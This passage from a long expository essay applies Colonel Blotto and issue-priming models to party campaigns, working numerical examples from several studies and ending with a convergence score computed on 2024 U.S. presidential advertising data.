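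Classification errors can easily reverse small differences between parties. If each platform has 1,000 sentences and the true difference on an issue is two points, independent errors at this rate would award the issue to the wrong party about 35 per cent of the time. If the true score is 4:3, one wrongly awarded issue can reverse the result. The accuracy figures also come from recent programmes, and the classifiers may be less accurate on the language of the 1960s.

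Yamshchikov and Rezagholi were surprised that the two parties' shares stayed close together on each issue. The classifiers would make the shares look closer than they were. But if the shares really were close, this would count against the original Blotto game. Under the auction rule with equal budgets and seven issues, the parties choose their allocations independently, and their shares of effort on an issue should differ by 9.5 percentage points on average. Similar shares fit the lottery rule better, under which both parties divide their budgets in the same proportions.

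The scores also depend on how the issues are divided into categories. Suppose the Democrats lead on four issues, including social policy and target groups, and the Republicans lead on the other three. Merging social policy and target groups into one category would turn the Democrats' 4:3 win into a 3:3 draw, even if both platforms stayed the same.

### Simulating issues that come and go

Yamshchikov and Rezagholi also built a simulation to see whether simple rules would produce similar patterns. It has seven issues and a long series of elections, and it works as follows:

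1. Each party starts with a random allocation of its budget.
2. Chance determines which issues are active, meaning that voters care about them in this election.
3. The parties' spending on the active issues determines the winner.
4. On each active issue, each party moves its spending part of the way towards what its rival spent. It then rescales its allocation to fit its budget, and the next election begins.

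In step 2, each issue *j* has a basic probability $p_j$ of being active, which falls if it has been active recently. If it was active in a fraction $a_j$ of the last *m* elections, the probability is

$$p_j\,(1-a_j).$$

Suppose crime has a basic probability of 0.9 and *m* is 3. If crime was active in two of the last three elections, its probability of being active again is 0.3. If it was active in all three, the probability is zero. Yamshchikov and Rezagholi wanted the political landscape to keep changing, so that no issue could stay important forever.

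The imitation in step 4 gradually removes the differences between the parties. In the main example, each party moves a tenth of the way towards its rival, so before rescaling, a ten-point gap on an active issue shrinks to eight points after one election and to about three after five. The parties converge because the rule makes them copy each other, whether or not copying wins elections. In the original Blotto game, by contrast, a party's best reply to (4, 3, 3) in the ten-unit example was (0, 5, 5), which abandons the rival's strongest issue.

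Yamshchikov and Rezagholi describe two patterns in the results. If parties adjust quickly and issues are rarely active, the lead changes hands often, which they call "competitive democracy". If parties adjust slowly and the basic probabilities are close to 1, one party stays in power thanks to a good starting position. It loses only briefly, when an issue that favours it becomes inactive.

The simulation's match with the platform data was judged by general appearance. A stronger test would compare how often the lead changes in the simulation and in the data, and check whether a simpler random process fits the data equally well.

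### A winning rule that isn't Blotto

In words, Yamshchikov and Rezagholi describe a Blotto game under the auction rule, won by the party that takes the most issues. Their formula is different. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the amounts that parties A and B spend on issue *j*, party A wins the election when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,(x_j-y_j)>0,$$

where $w_j$ is 1 if the issue is active and 0 if it isn't. The formula adds up the differences in spending, so a large lead on one issue can outweigh small deficits on several others.

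Suppose two parties each have 100 units to spend across seven issues. Party A spends 16 on each of five issues and 10 on each of the other two, while party B spends 12 on each of the five and 20 on each of the two. A leads by 4 units on five issues, and B leads by 10 units on two.

| Active issues | Issues won, A to B | Sum of differences | Winner under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5:2 | 20 − 20 = 0 | draw |
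| All but one of A's | 4:2 | 16 − 20 = −4 | B |
| All but one of B's | 5:1 | 20 − 10 = 10 | A |

If the parties have equal budgets and every issue is active, the differences always add up to zero and every election is a draw. If some issues are inactive, the party that put less of its budget into them wins. The formula can't explain the platform scores, because they count all seven issues and give each party the same total of 100 per cent, so it would predict a draw in every election.

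The formula also makes the second pattern, long dominance by one party, hard to explain. If an issue is active in a fraction *q* of elections in the long run, step 2 implies that

$$q=p(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

No issue can be active more than half of the time, because *p* is below 1. This contradicts Yamshchikov and Rezagholi's explanation of the dominance, which is that most issues are active most of the time. When every *p* is close to 1, each issue is active in about half of the elections, and any set of active issues is about as likely as the set of all the others. With equal budgets, a party that wins when one of these sets is active loses when the other is, so slow-moving parties should win about equally often. Perhaps the simulation used a slightly different rule from the printed one, or the dominance appeared by luck in a short run.

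Yamshchikov and Rezagholi suggest that a poorer party could do well by investing in a "special interest" that only occasionally matters to voters. They didn't test this, because their simulations gave both parties the same budget, but the formula supports it. Suppose party A spreads 100 units evenly over seven issues, party B has 60 units, and each issue is active half of the time, independently of the others. If B also spread its units evenly, it would never win. If it puts all 60 on the environment, it wins whenever the environment is active along with no more than three other issues, which happens in 33 per cent of elections.

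### When issues are linked

In the models described so far, winning health care is worth the same whether or not a party also wins taxes. General Blotto games, introduced in 2009, drop this assumption by letting combinations of battlefields have their own value. They also allow payoffs other than winning or losing a battlefield.

Suppose the two parties with ten units each again compete over health care, taxes and crime, and a party that wins both health care and taxes gets an extra point. Against (4, 3, 3), the reply (0, 5, 5) still wins by two points to one, but (5, 5, 0) now wins by three to one. The extra point makes it more attractive to win health care and taxes together, but it also gives the rival a reason to win at least one of them, for instance by answering (5, 5, 0) with (0, 6, 4).

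This game still has no pure equilibrium. Any announced allocation loses to the same kind of reply as in the original game, because that reply leaves the announcing party winning only one issue and therefore without the bonus.

Linking the issues differently can remove the need to randomise. Suppose voters judge health care and taxes together, so that the pair is worth one point in total. The point goes to the party ahead on more of the two issues, and the parties share it if they are level. If crime is worth slightly more than one point, both parties should put all ten units on crime. A party that moved even one unit elsewhere would lose crime and could win at most the pair. The predicted result is complete convergence, as in the earlier case where one issue outweighs all the others.

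Most General Blotto games, like the first example, have no pure equilibrium, but they can be more predictable than the original game if parties learn from experience. A standard model of learning, called replicator dynamics, starts with a large population of players who use different strategies. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer.

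Making the game more realistic can make its behaviour simpler. If players in the original three-issue game use only (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 5) and (2, 6, 2), each allocation loses to the next and the last loses to the first, so their popularity rises and falls in an endless cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the second linked game, putting everything on crime beats every other allocation, so it spreads until nearly everyone does it.

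Links between battlefields also matter outside politics. Stephenson studies players with fixed budgets and gives the example of drug companies, which may gain more from persuading patients if they have already persuaded doctors.

An election awards one prize for all the issues together. Osório (2018), in *Conflict and Competition over Multi-Issues*, compared contests that award a separate prize for each issue with contests that combine the parties' efforts on all issues and award a single prize. The single prize tends to lead to more total effort.

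How a party should divide its effort between issues depends on whether the returns to effort diminish or increase. Suppose a party has 100 units of effort for two equally important issues, and its effect on voters is the sum of the square roots of its effort on each. An even split gives a total effect of 14.1, compared with 10 if all the effort goes to one issue. If the effect is the sum of the squares, an even split gives 5,000 and concentration gives 10,000. Osório finds the same general pattern, with parties covering all issues when returns diminish and focusing on one when they increase. If returns diminish for one party and increase for the other, the first may cover every issue while the second specialises.

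Yamshchikov and Rezagholi's formula lies exactly between these two cases. Each extra unit spent on an active issue has the same effect, however much a party has already spent there. If all issues are active, how a party divides its budget makes no difference.

### Propaganda battles over two issues

Another group of models follows voters over the course of a campaign. In Petrov and Proncheva (2019), in *Modeling Position Selection by Individuals During Information Warfare with a Two-Component Agenda*, two parties, Left and Right, divide their broadcasting between two issues. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ measure how strongly a voter leans towards Right on each issue, with negative numbers for Left. The voter supports Right if

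$$g\,z_1+(1-g)\,z_2>0,$$

where $g$ is the salience of the first issue and $1-g$ that of the second. A voter who leans towards Right by 2 on security and towards Left by 1 on the economy supports Right if security makes up more than a third of the agenda. Petrov and Proncheva had in mind the 2004 presidential race, in which Bush emphasised security and Kerry the economy.

Each voter starts with a fixed attitude on each issue. Broadcasts and conversations then shift the voter's position towards one party or the other, and the shift fades over time if nothing renews it. Broadcasting also moves an issue's salience towards that issue's share of the two parties' combined airtime. A broadcast on an issue therefore helps the party that pays for it and makes the issue more important for everyone.

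Petrov and Proncheva turned this into a Blotto game by giving Left six units of airtime and Right five, to divide between two issues in whole units. They calculated the result for all 42 pairs of allocations. Voters belong to two communities and talk mostly to people in their own. Most voters in both communities have centrist views on the first issue. On the second, one community leans right and the other left.

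This game has a pure equilibrium in which both parties spend everything on the second, divisive issue. Left wins about 60 per cent of all voters, a lead of 0.39 on a scale where each community counts as 1. If Right moved one unit to the first issue, Left's lead would grow to 1.02. Right would be the only party spending on the first issue, but that issue would make up only an eleventh of the agenda, and Right's deficit on the second would double from one unit to two.

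Conversations can also magnify a small lead, because a party with more supporters has more people arguing for it. In a simpler version without separate communities, Petrov and Proncheva examined when two equally strong parties would stay level. The balance is more likely to last if people influence one another weakly, persuasion fades quickly, and attitudes vary widely. Roughly equal media coverage of the two issues generally helps too.

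In *Blotto Game in a Propaganda Battle*, Podlipskaia (2022) changed the model so that each extra unit of airtime persuades fewer people than the last. Conversations now also affect the agenda, and most voters are centrists on both issues. This time Right has six units and Left has five. The table gives Right's final share of supporters for some of the 42 combinations, with airtime on the first issue listed before airtime on the second.

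| Right's allocation | Against Left's 0 + 5 | Against Left's 1 + 4 | Against Left's 5 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 0 | 61.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 + 3 | 52.1% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| 0 + 6 | 54.7% | 58.0% | 59.8% |

Right does better by concentrating on either issue than by splitting its airtime evenly. Podlipskaia found similar results with other settings and concluded that parties should put all or nearly all of their airtime into one issue.

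Podlipskaia reports a pure equilibrium in which Right plays 6 + 0 and Left plays 1 + 4, but the printed numbers don't quite support this. Against 1 + 4, Right would do slightly better with 0 + 6. Left would then switch to 0 + 5, Right would return to 6 + 0, and Left would go back to 1 + 4. The familiar Blotto cycle therefore remains, but it matters little because Right can guarantee itself 57.4 per cent and Left can hold it to 58.0 per cent.

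In this cycle the parties sometimes stress different issues and sometimes the same one, whereas Petrov and Proncheva's parties always meet on the divisive issue. The models differ in both their voters and their returns to airtime, so comparing these examples can't show which difference matters more. Neither example uses data from a real campaign. Podlipskaia suggests measuring airtime by searching descriptions of political talk shows for keywords, and public attention with Google search data.

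In Podlipskaia's model, parties gain from concentrating their airtime, even though extra airtime has diminishing returns, because airtime also changes the agenda. Suppose that Left plays 1 + 4 and that persuasion, ignoring conversations, equals the square root of airtime. If Right plays 3 + 3, it leads by 0.73 on the first issue and trails by 0.27 on the second. Weighting each issue by the salience Podlipskaia reports gives Right an overall lead of 0.09. If Right plays 6 + 0, it leads by 1.45 on the first issue and trails by 2 on the second. But the first issue now makes up 64 per cent of the agenda instead of 36 per cent, so Right's overall lead rises to 0.21.

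## Does spending on an issue win it, or only make it matter more?

In the Blotto game, a party that spends more on health care does better on health care. The main objection to applying the game to policy issues is that real advertisements may only make an issue matter more to voters, which helps whichever party they already preferred on it. A party could therefore lose votes by outspending its rival on an issue.

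Yamshchikov and Rezagholi assumed this problem away when they counted the larger share of a platform as a victory on the issue.

### A game of pure priming

Shaki and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which campaigns change salience and nothing else. Before the campaign, issue *i* has salience $\sigma_i$, and these starting weights add up to 1. The parties together spend $w_i$ on the issue. Each unit raises its weight by $\rho_i$, which is larger for issues that are easier to bring to voters' attention. Let $q_i$ be the share of voters who would choose party A if issue *i* were the only one. If there are two parties and nobody abstains, A's vote share is

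$$V_A=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(\sigma_i+\rho_i w_i)}{\sum_i(\sigma_i+\rho_i w_i)}.$$

Shaki and colleagues show that one number for each party on each issue is enough to calculate the result, even when voters differ in their opinions and starting priorities.

Suppose voters prefer party A by 70 to 30 on health care and party B by 60 to 40 on crime. Both issues start with a weight of 0.5, each party has a budget of 0.5, and one unit of spending adds one unit of weight. The table gives A's share of the vote.

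| | B stresses health care | B stresses crime |
|---|---|---|
| **A stresses health care** | 62.5% | 55% |
| **A splits its budget evenly** | 58.75% | 51.25% |
| **A stresses crime** | 55% | 47.5% |

Whatever the other party does, A does best by spending on health care and B by spending on crime. The parties therefore stress different issues, and A wins 55 per cent. If B answered A's health care campaign with one of its own, health care would become three times as important as crime, and half of the increase would come from B's own spending.

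We can see why from the effect of one more unit of spending on issue *i*:

$$\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\rho_i\,(q_i-V_A)}{\sum_j(\sigma_j+\rho_j w_j)}.$$

Extra attention to an issue helps A only if A does better on that issue than it does overall, and helps B only if A does worse.

A party also has no reason to split its budget. As A moves money from crime to health care, its vote share rises in a straight line. The line can bend if some voters abstain or if some issues are easier to prime than others, but Shaki and colleagues prove that the vote share still either rises throughout, falls throughout, or stays the same. Splitting the money therefore can't win more votes than putting it all on the better of the two issues. The same reasoning works for any number of issues, so at least one of a party's best replies to a fixed allocation puts everything on a single issue.

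In the example, each party's best issue doesn't depend on what its rival does. When it does depend on the rival, Shaki and colleagues find an equilibrium for two parties with a step-by-step procedure. Each party starts on its weakest issue, and the parties take turns moving to a stronger one whenever that would win more votes. A party never needs to reverse one of these moves, because the rival's later moves don't make the weaker issue attractive again. The process therefore stops, and it stops at a pure equilibrium in which each party campaigns on one issue. (With three or more candidates in a winner-take-all election, there may be no equilibrium at all.)

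A party doesn't always campaign on the issue where it has the most support. Suppose a party would win 50 per cent of the vote without a campaign, has a budget of 0.5, and faces a rival that spends nothing. Campaigning on an issue where it has 70 per cent support would raise its share to 56.7 per cent. Campaigning on an issue where it has 65 per cent support, but which is three times as easy to prime, would raise its share to 59 per cent.

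Unlike in Blotto, neither party in the priming game needs to hide its plans or randomise. In the ten-unit Blotto game, a party that had seen its rival's allocation could always beat it. In the priming game, A can announce that it will spend everything on health care without changing B's best choice.

Money also buys less in the priming game, because voters' existing opinions limit what a campaign can achieve. In the example, B would need three times A's budget to bring A down to 50 per cent, and no budget could bring A below 40 per cent, its share when only crime matters. In the Blotto game, a party with a large enough advantage in resources wins every issue.

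Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates usually divide their budgets among several issues. They suggest that their model doesn't reproduce this because each unit of spending in it raises salience by the same amount, and that diminishing returns would lead to more balanced campaigns. This seems only partly right. Diminishing returns would lead a party to spread its money over several of its good issues, but they wouldn't change the sign of $q_i-V_A$, so in the example A would still spend nothing on crime. Diminishing returns therefore can't explain why two parties talk about the same issue.

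### Can an issue be good for both parties?

According to Amorós and Puy (2007), in *Dialogue or Issue Divergence in the Political Campaign?*, the political scientist Adam Simon made the general argument in 2002 that no issue can work to the advantage of both candidates, so rational candidates never discuss the same one. William Riker had found a similar pattern in the campaign over ratifying the U.S. Constitution. A side with a clear advantage on an issue stressed it while the other side dropped it, and both sides dropped issues on which neither had an advantage.

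Simon's argument applies even to a party that trails on every issue. Suppose voters prefer A by 70 to 30 on health care and by 60 to 40 on crime, with the same weights and budgets as before. If A stresses health care and B stays silent, A wins 66.7 per cent of the vote. If B campaigns on crime, A's share falls to 65 per cent. Under the auction rule, a party wastes any money it spends on an issue it still loses, but here B's spending helps it by drawing attention away from health care, where it trails by more.

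In *Polarization and Issue Selection in Electoral Campaigns*, Dragu and Fan (2023) prove a version of Simon's result for parties that take positions on two issues and pay for each advertisement instead of dividing a fixed budget. In a pure equilibrium, the parties never advertise on the same issue. If both did, an extra advertisement on that issue would have to raise both parties' vote shares, which is impossible.

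Dragu and Fan mainly ask whether parties prefer issues that divide voters or issues that divide the parties. Neither party advertises an issue on which the parties agree, however much voters disagree about it, because making it more important would change no votes. If the parties disagree but voters are unanimous, the party closer to the voters advertises the issue. In the published version, *The politics of polarization*, Dragu and Fan use this to explain why some policies stay off the agenda even when most citizens want a change.

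A losing party has an incentive to emphasise issues on which the parties are far apart. Suppose voters' preferences for party A over party B follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 on both abortion and pensions, but the parties are further apart on abortion, so the standard deviation is 2 on abortion and 1 on pensions. If opinions on the two issues are unrelated, A would win 60 per cent of the vote on abortion alone and 69 per cent on pensions alone. It would win 67 per cent if the issues had equal weight, and 62 per cent if abortion had 80 per cent of the weight. B therefore wants voters to think about abortion. Dragu and Fan prove that, when the average lead is the same on both issues, there is no pure equilibrium in which the leading party advertises the more divisive issue and the trailing party the less divisive one.

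Voters may also notice such differences without any advertising. In a model by Salvatore Nunnari and Jan Zápal, voters put too much weight on whichever aspect of policy the platforms differ on most. A party could then change an issue's salience by changing its position. For instance, a party that trailed on climate policy could move closer to its rival's position, which would make climate matter less. The Blotto game has no equivalent, because its parties can't change how much an issue is worth or take the same position on it.

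### A party that leads on everything

Amorós and Puy (2013) found a case in which priming alone leads both parties to the same issue. In their model, voters' ideal policies on two issues are spread evenly over a square, with one axis for each issue. Each voter backs the party whose positions are closer to her own, and salience determines how much the distance on each issue counts.

Amorós and Puy borrow two terms from international trade theory. A party has an absolute advantage on an issue if it would win a majority when only that issue mattered. Its comparative advantage on the issue is the vote share it would win in that case minus the share it would win if only the other issue mattered. If each party has an absolute advantage on a different issue, each spends its whole budget on the issue where it has that advantage, as in the priming game.

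The result can change if party A leads on both issues. Suppose A would win 60 per cent of the vote on either issue alone, and the parties are equally far apart on both. Since opinions on the two issues are unrelated, 36 per cent of voters prefer A on both, 16 per cent prefer B on both, and 48 per cent prefer A on one and B on the other. When only one issue matters, A wins half of this last group. When both matter equally, A wins two thirds of it, because voters who agree with A on an issue tend to feel more strongly about it than those who agree with B. A's total share is then 68 per cent, up from 60 per cent on either issue alone.

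A therefore wants the two issues to stay in balance, and B wants either one to dominate. Suppose each issue starts with a weight of 0.5 and each party has a budget of 0.1. A gets 68 per cent if the parties stress different issues and 67.1 per cent if they stress the same one. B wants to campaign on the same issue as A, while A wants to campaign on a different one, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, A divides its budget evenly, and B tosses a coin and puts everything on one issue. A then gets 67.8 per cent, and both parties always spend something on the issue that B's coin selects.

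This looks a little like Blotto, since B has to be unpredictable. But B gains only because the issue it picks draws attention away from the other one. It isn't trying to win that issue, and it still trails there by 60 to 40. So two parties that campaign on the same issue aren't necessarily competing to persuade anyone.

The convergence disappears if A's comparative advantage is large enough. With the same budgets, if A keeps its 60 per cent on one issue but would win more than about 66 per cent on the other, A stresses its better issue and B stresses the one where it trails by less. Larger budgets make convergence more likely, and if both parties had 0.2 to spend, the threshold would rise to about 70 per cent.

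These results don't contradict Dragu and Fan's, which apply only to pure equilibria, but they suggest that priming alone produces convergence only under special conditions. In this example, less than one percentage point of the vote is at stake.

Convergence could also come from the order in which candidates speak. In *(Not) Addressing Issues in Electoral Campaigns*, Barberà and Gerber model candidates who decide whether to raise an issue or reply to one their opponent has raised, knowing that either choice may bring further issues into the campaign. Their model can produce both convergence and divergence. Basu and Knowles (2025) note in *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* that this framework can account for essentially any pattern, which makes it hard to test.

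Dragu and Fan suggested in 2016 that parties that seem to share an issue may be stressing different aspects of it. If one party talks about the price of insulin and the other about waiting times, a researcher who codes both as health care would report convergence, even though in the theory they are two issues.

### Winning the issue before the campaign

So far, voters' opinions of the parties on each issue have been fixed. Aragonès, Castanheira and Giani, in *Electoral Competition through Issue Selection*, let parties improve them by developing better policy proposals before the campaign begins. Persuasion and priming then happen at different times:

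1. Each party chooses how much to invest in the quality of its proposals on three issues. It has a reputation for competence on one of them, which makes good proposals there cheaper to develop. Its rival has such a reputation on another issue, and the third is neutral.
2. Each party divides its campaign time among the issues, which changes their salience.
3. Voters compare the proposals, weighting each issue by its salience.

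In the second stage, each party spends all its campaign time on the issue where its proposal compares best with its rival's. A party with worse proposals on every issue talks about the one where the gap is smallest.

Aragonès and colleagues find that priming has two opposite effects on how much the parties spend in the first stage. It saves them money on the neutral issue, which they can neglect because they plan to keep it out of the campaign. But a campaign also exposes all voters to the same messages, which makes their priorities more alike. A small improvement in a proposal then changes more votes at once, so both parties have to invest more.

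Their formulas show how the two effects compare. Let $\beta$ be the campaign's weight in voters' final priorities, from 0 (no priming) to 1 (complete control). Suppose a proposal of a given quality costs a party five times as much on any other issue as on its own. The table gives the investments in the only possible pure equilibrium, with costs measured so that winning every vote is worth 1.

| Strength of priming, $\beta$ | Quality on own issue | Quality on rival's issue | Quality on neutral issue | Total cost to each party |
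|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Each party wins half of the votes, worth 0.5, but at $\beta=0.4$ its investment in proposals offsets almost all of that. When $\beta$ is above about 0.41, a party would do better by investing nothing, so the pure-strategy equilibrium no longer exists. According to Aragonès and colleagues, strong priming forces the parties to attack each other on every issue, and sometimes one takes over an issue that its rival used to own.

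Their example of such a takeover is education in the 2000 presidential election. Voters traditionally trusted Democrats more on education, but George W. Bush campaigned on a new plan, No Child Left Behind. In Gallup polls, 75 per cent of independents and half of Democrats viewed the plan favourably. A takeover is more likely when reputations give the parties only small cost advantages.

In this model, the parties' competition most resembles Blotto while they are writing their programmes. At that stage, investment can win an issue, the parties' investments oppose each other, and neither party may be able to settle on a fixed plan. The advertising that follows is only priming, which makes an issue matter more to voters. A researcher who measured only advertising would see two parties avoiding each other and might miss the earlier contest.

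### When persuasion and priming happen together

In *Campaign contests*, a single advertisement both persuades voters on an issue and primes them, making the issue matter more to their vote. If persuasion is effective enough, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which both candidates campaign on both issues. Priming alone could not produce this equilibrium. Each candidate still outspends the rival on the issue where he or she has a comparative advantage.

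For example, suppose voters prefer A by 60 to 40 on health care and B by 60 to 40 on crime, with starting weights and budgets of 0.5 as before. Suppose also that a party gains $0.2\sqrt{x}$ in support on an issue by spending $x$ on it, and loses support in the same way when its rival spends there. In equilibrium, each party puts 93 per cent of its budget on its own issue and 7 per cent on its rival's, because the first few advertisements on the rival's issue persuade enough voters to make up for the attention they attract. If persuasion is twice as effective, each party spends 11 per cent on its rival's issue.

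These parties address the same issues, but they are still far from the complete convergence that the lottery rule predicts. To find out when the Blotto reading holds, we can combine the priming formula with the lottery rule. As in the earlier discussion of head starts, treat each party's reputation on an issue as money it has already spent there, $a_i$ for party A and $b_i$ for party B, and let $h_i=a_i+b_i$. A large $h_i$ means that voters hold firm opinions, which take a lot of money to change. If the parties spend $x_i$ and $y_i$, A's support on the issue is

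$$P_i=\frac{a_i+x_i}{h_i+x_i+y_i}.$$

The issue's weight is $\sigma_i+\rho(x_i+y_i)$, with the same $\rho$ for every issue. Multiplying the weight by A's support and rearranging gives

$$\bigl(\sigma_i+\rho(x_i+y_i)\bigr)P_i=\rho\,(a_i+x_i)+(\sigma_i-\rho h_i)\,P_i .$$

A's vote share is the sum of these terms over all issues, divided by the total weight. If both parties spend their whole budgets, the total weight is fixed, and so is the sum of the $\rho(a_i+x_i)$ terms. The only part that depends on how the parties divide their money is

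$$\sum_i(\sigma_i-\rho h_i)\,P_i .$$

This is the objective of a Blotto game under the lottery rule with head starts, in which issue *i* is worth $\sigma_i-\rho h_i$. Priming doesn't destroy the Blotto game as long as this value is positive on every issue. It only makes each issue worth less than its salience. The condition is

$$h_i<\frac{\sigma_i}{\rho}.$$

The left side is the spending that would count for as much as voters' existing opinions on the issue. The right side is the spending that would double the issue's weight. So the Blotto reading holds if spending changes opinions about the parties more easily than it changes the importance of the issue.

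The earlier example, in which A leads by 70 to 30 on health care and trails by 60 to 40 on crime, shows what happens on either side of this threshold. The starting weights and budgets are again 0.5, and $\rho$ is 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

| Firmness of opinions on each issue, $h$ | A's spending on health care and crime | B's spending on health care and crime | A's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
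| 0.1 | 0.235 and 0.265 | 0.265 and 0.235 | 50.8% |
| 0.5 | any division | any division | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 54.0% |
| Opinions never change | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 55.0% |

When opinions are soft, both parties campaign on both issues in nearly equal amounts. At the threshold between soft and firm opinions, persuasion and priming cancel out, and how either party divides its money makes no difference. When opinions are firm, each party stays on its own issue, even though its advertisements still persuade some voters. The Blotto reading therefore requires persuasion to outweigh priming.

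The soft-opinion case differs from *Campaign contests* in one respect. A spends slightly less than B on health care, A's own strong issue, because the lottery rule lets a good reputation replace spending, whereas in Denter's model each candidate spends more than the rival on their own strong issue. The result depends on how reputation and advertising combine in voters' minds, which a Blotto model has to assume.

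In both approaches, the most important issue may not attract the most money. *Campaign contests* shows that a relatively unimportant issue can receive most of the spending and decide the election, which can make the less popular candidate the favourite. The formula above gives one reason. Suppose the economy has a starting weight of 0.6 and housing 0.4, but voters' opinions of the parties are much firmer on the economy ($h$ is 0.35 for the economy and 0.05 for housing). The economy is then worth 0.25 to the parties and housing 0.35. If the parties have equal reputations and budgets of 0.5 each, they spend about 77 per cent of their money on housing.

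### Where the condition is likely to hold

The condition is easier to meet on an issue that voters already consider important. During a recession, more advertisements about the economy can hardly make it more salient, so their main effect would have to be to change which party voters trust to handle it. The condition should also be easier to meet on new issues, where voters haven't yet decided which party they prefer, and for candidates who aren't well known. The Blotto reading is hardest to defend on issues that one party owns, because voters' opinions about which party handles them better are firm by definition.

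If voters' priorities become harder to change as election day approaches, $\rho$ falls and the threshold rises, so parties that avoid each other's issues early in a campaign might compete on the same issues later. The parties' beliefs about what can still be changed would matter as much as their remaining money.

Basu and Knowles predict the same shift for a different reason. In their model, campaigning on an issue raises its salience and tells voters where the party stands. Voters who care about an issue assume the worst about a party whose position they don't know, so they avoid it. A party therefore has a reason to address an important issue even if most voters dislike its position, because silence would lose it the minority who agree. Basu and Knowles call this the revelation incentive.

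Under their assumptions, all parties campaign on all issues in equilibrium, but put more emphasis on issues that are already salient and on those where they have a comparative advantage. If one issue is much more important to voters than the rest, every party talks mainly about that one. The mathematical results depend on assuming that voters fear the worst and on restricting what information reaches them. Basu and Knowles also simulated two parties and two issues with voters who weigh the possibilities by their probabilities, and found similar patterns as long as the parties' positions weren't too extreme.

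Revelation differs from Blotto because one party's spending doesn't have to undo the other's. If a Green party and a conservative party both explain their climate policies, each can keep the voters who agree with it. Under the lottery rule, equal extra spending by two evenly matched parties would cancel out.

A campaign in which both parties talk about the most important issue could therefore result from persuasion, revelation, or a trailing party's attempt to crowd out other subjects. Records of what parties talk about can't separate these explanations. A researcher would also need to ask voters, before and after they see the advertisements, how important the issue is to them, whether they know each party's position, and which party they prefer on it. Only a shift in preference on the issue toward the party that paid would show that spending wins issues as the Blotto game assumes.

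## How do real parties divide their attention among issues?

The three main models predict different patterns in what parties talk about, so researchers can compare each prediction with the record of a campaign.

| Model | How the parties divide their attention | What a smaller budget changes |
|---|---|---|
| Auction rule | Unpredictably, with new proportions in each campaign | The poorer party skips some issues, and not always the same ones |
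| Lottery rule | Both in the same proportions, which follow the value of each issue | The poorer party spends less on everything but keeps the same proportions |
| Pure priming | Each party on the issue that helps it most | Usually nothing about the choice of issue |

Political scientists had a version of the third prediction long before anyone formulated the priming game. William Riker found two patterns in the campaign over the U.S. Constitution. He called them the dominance principle, under which the losing side on an issue leaves it to the winning side, and the dispersion principle, under which both sides drop an issue that neither is winning.

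John Petrocik's theory of issue ownership gives a reason for the first principle. Parties earn their reputations over decades, largely by looking after the groups that support them, and a campaign of a few months is too short to change them. Candidates therefore do best by getting voters to think about the problems their party is known for solving. Petrocik allowed an exception when a government performs badly, for example by presiding over a recession or a scandal. Its opponents then gain a temporary "lease" on that issue, whatever the parties' older reputations.

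The Blotto model differs most from Riker's account on the dispersion principle. Under the lottery rule, both parties spend heavily on an important issue on which they are evenly matched, whereas Riker expected both to abandon it.

### A score for overlap

Sigelman and Buell (2004), in *Avoidance or Engagement?*, tested the common complaint that American candidates talk past each other. They used a large database of statements by the major-party presidential candidates and their spokespeople in the eleven campaigns from 1960 to 2000. In most of these campaigns, the two sides divided their attention among issues in very similar ways.

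Their convergence score compares the percentages of attention that the two sides give to each issue. If these are $a_j$ and $b_j$ for issue *j*, the score is

$$C=100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j |a_j-b_j| .$$

The measure is 100 if both sides divide their attention identically and 0 if they have no issue in common. Adding up the smaller of the two sides' percentages on every issue gives the same number.

The score makes the table's predictions more exact. The lottery rule implies 100, and pure priming implies 0 when each party has its own best issue. Under the auction rule with equal budgets, the average score is 67, however many issues there are. With budgets of 100 and 60, it falls to 48. Two parties that chose at random among all possible ways to divide their attention over seven issues would average 54, so a score in the sixties is not much higher than chance.

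Sigelman and Buell's result counts against pure priming. It fits the lottery rule better, although that rule predicts that parties will divide their attention identically, and they found only "very similar" divisions.

Kaplan, Park and Ridout (2006) studied television advertising in U.S. Senate campaigns from 1998 to 2002 and also found more overlap in the issues opponents discussed than earlier research had. Overlap was greater in competitive races and smaller where one candidate had much more money than the other. The second finding supports the auction rule, since under the lottery rule a poorer candidate would still divide spending among issues in the same proportions as a richer one. But it could also be that a candidate who can afford only two or three different advertisements can't cover ten issues in any proportions.

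Researchers have found both patterns outside the United States. The Danish political scientists Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Peter Mortensen describe a common agenda that all parties in a multiparty system help shape and then have to respond to. Opposition parties are freer to focus on the issues that suit them, while governing parties have to answer for whatever comes up. Henrik Seeberg has proposed that both patterns occur because parties avoid each other's issues early in the electoral cycle and engage with them as the election approaches.

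### The 2024 presidential campaign

The Wesleyan Media Project (2024), a research group that records the issues mentioned in American political advertisements, published figures on eight issues in the race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The figures cover about 680,000 broadcasts by candidates, parties and outside groups between 22 July and 15 October. One advertisement can mention several issues, so the percentages add up to more than 100 and must be rescaled before the score is calculated.

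| Issue | Pro-Democratic ads that mention it | Pro-Republican ads that mention it | Democratic share, rescaled | Republican share, rescaled | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 20% | 0% | 13.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy and environment | 9% | 32% | 5.9 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| Guns | 0% | 1% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Health care | 28% | 7% | 18.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Housing | 27% | 25% | 17.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
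| Immigration | 13% | 37% | 8.5 | 20.8 | 8.5 |
| Inflation | 29% | 39% | 19.0 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Public safety | 27% | 37% | 17.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| Total | 153% | 178% | 100 | 100 | 69 |

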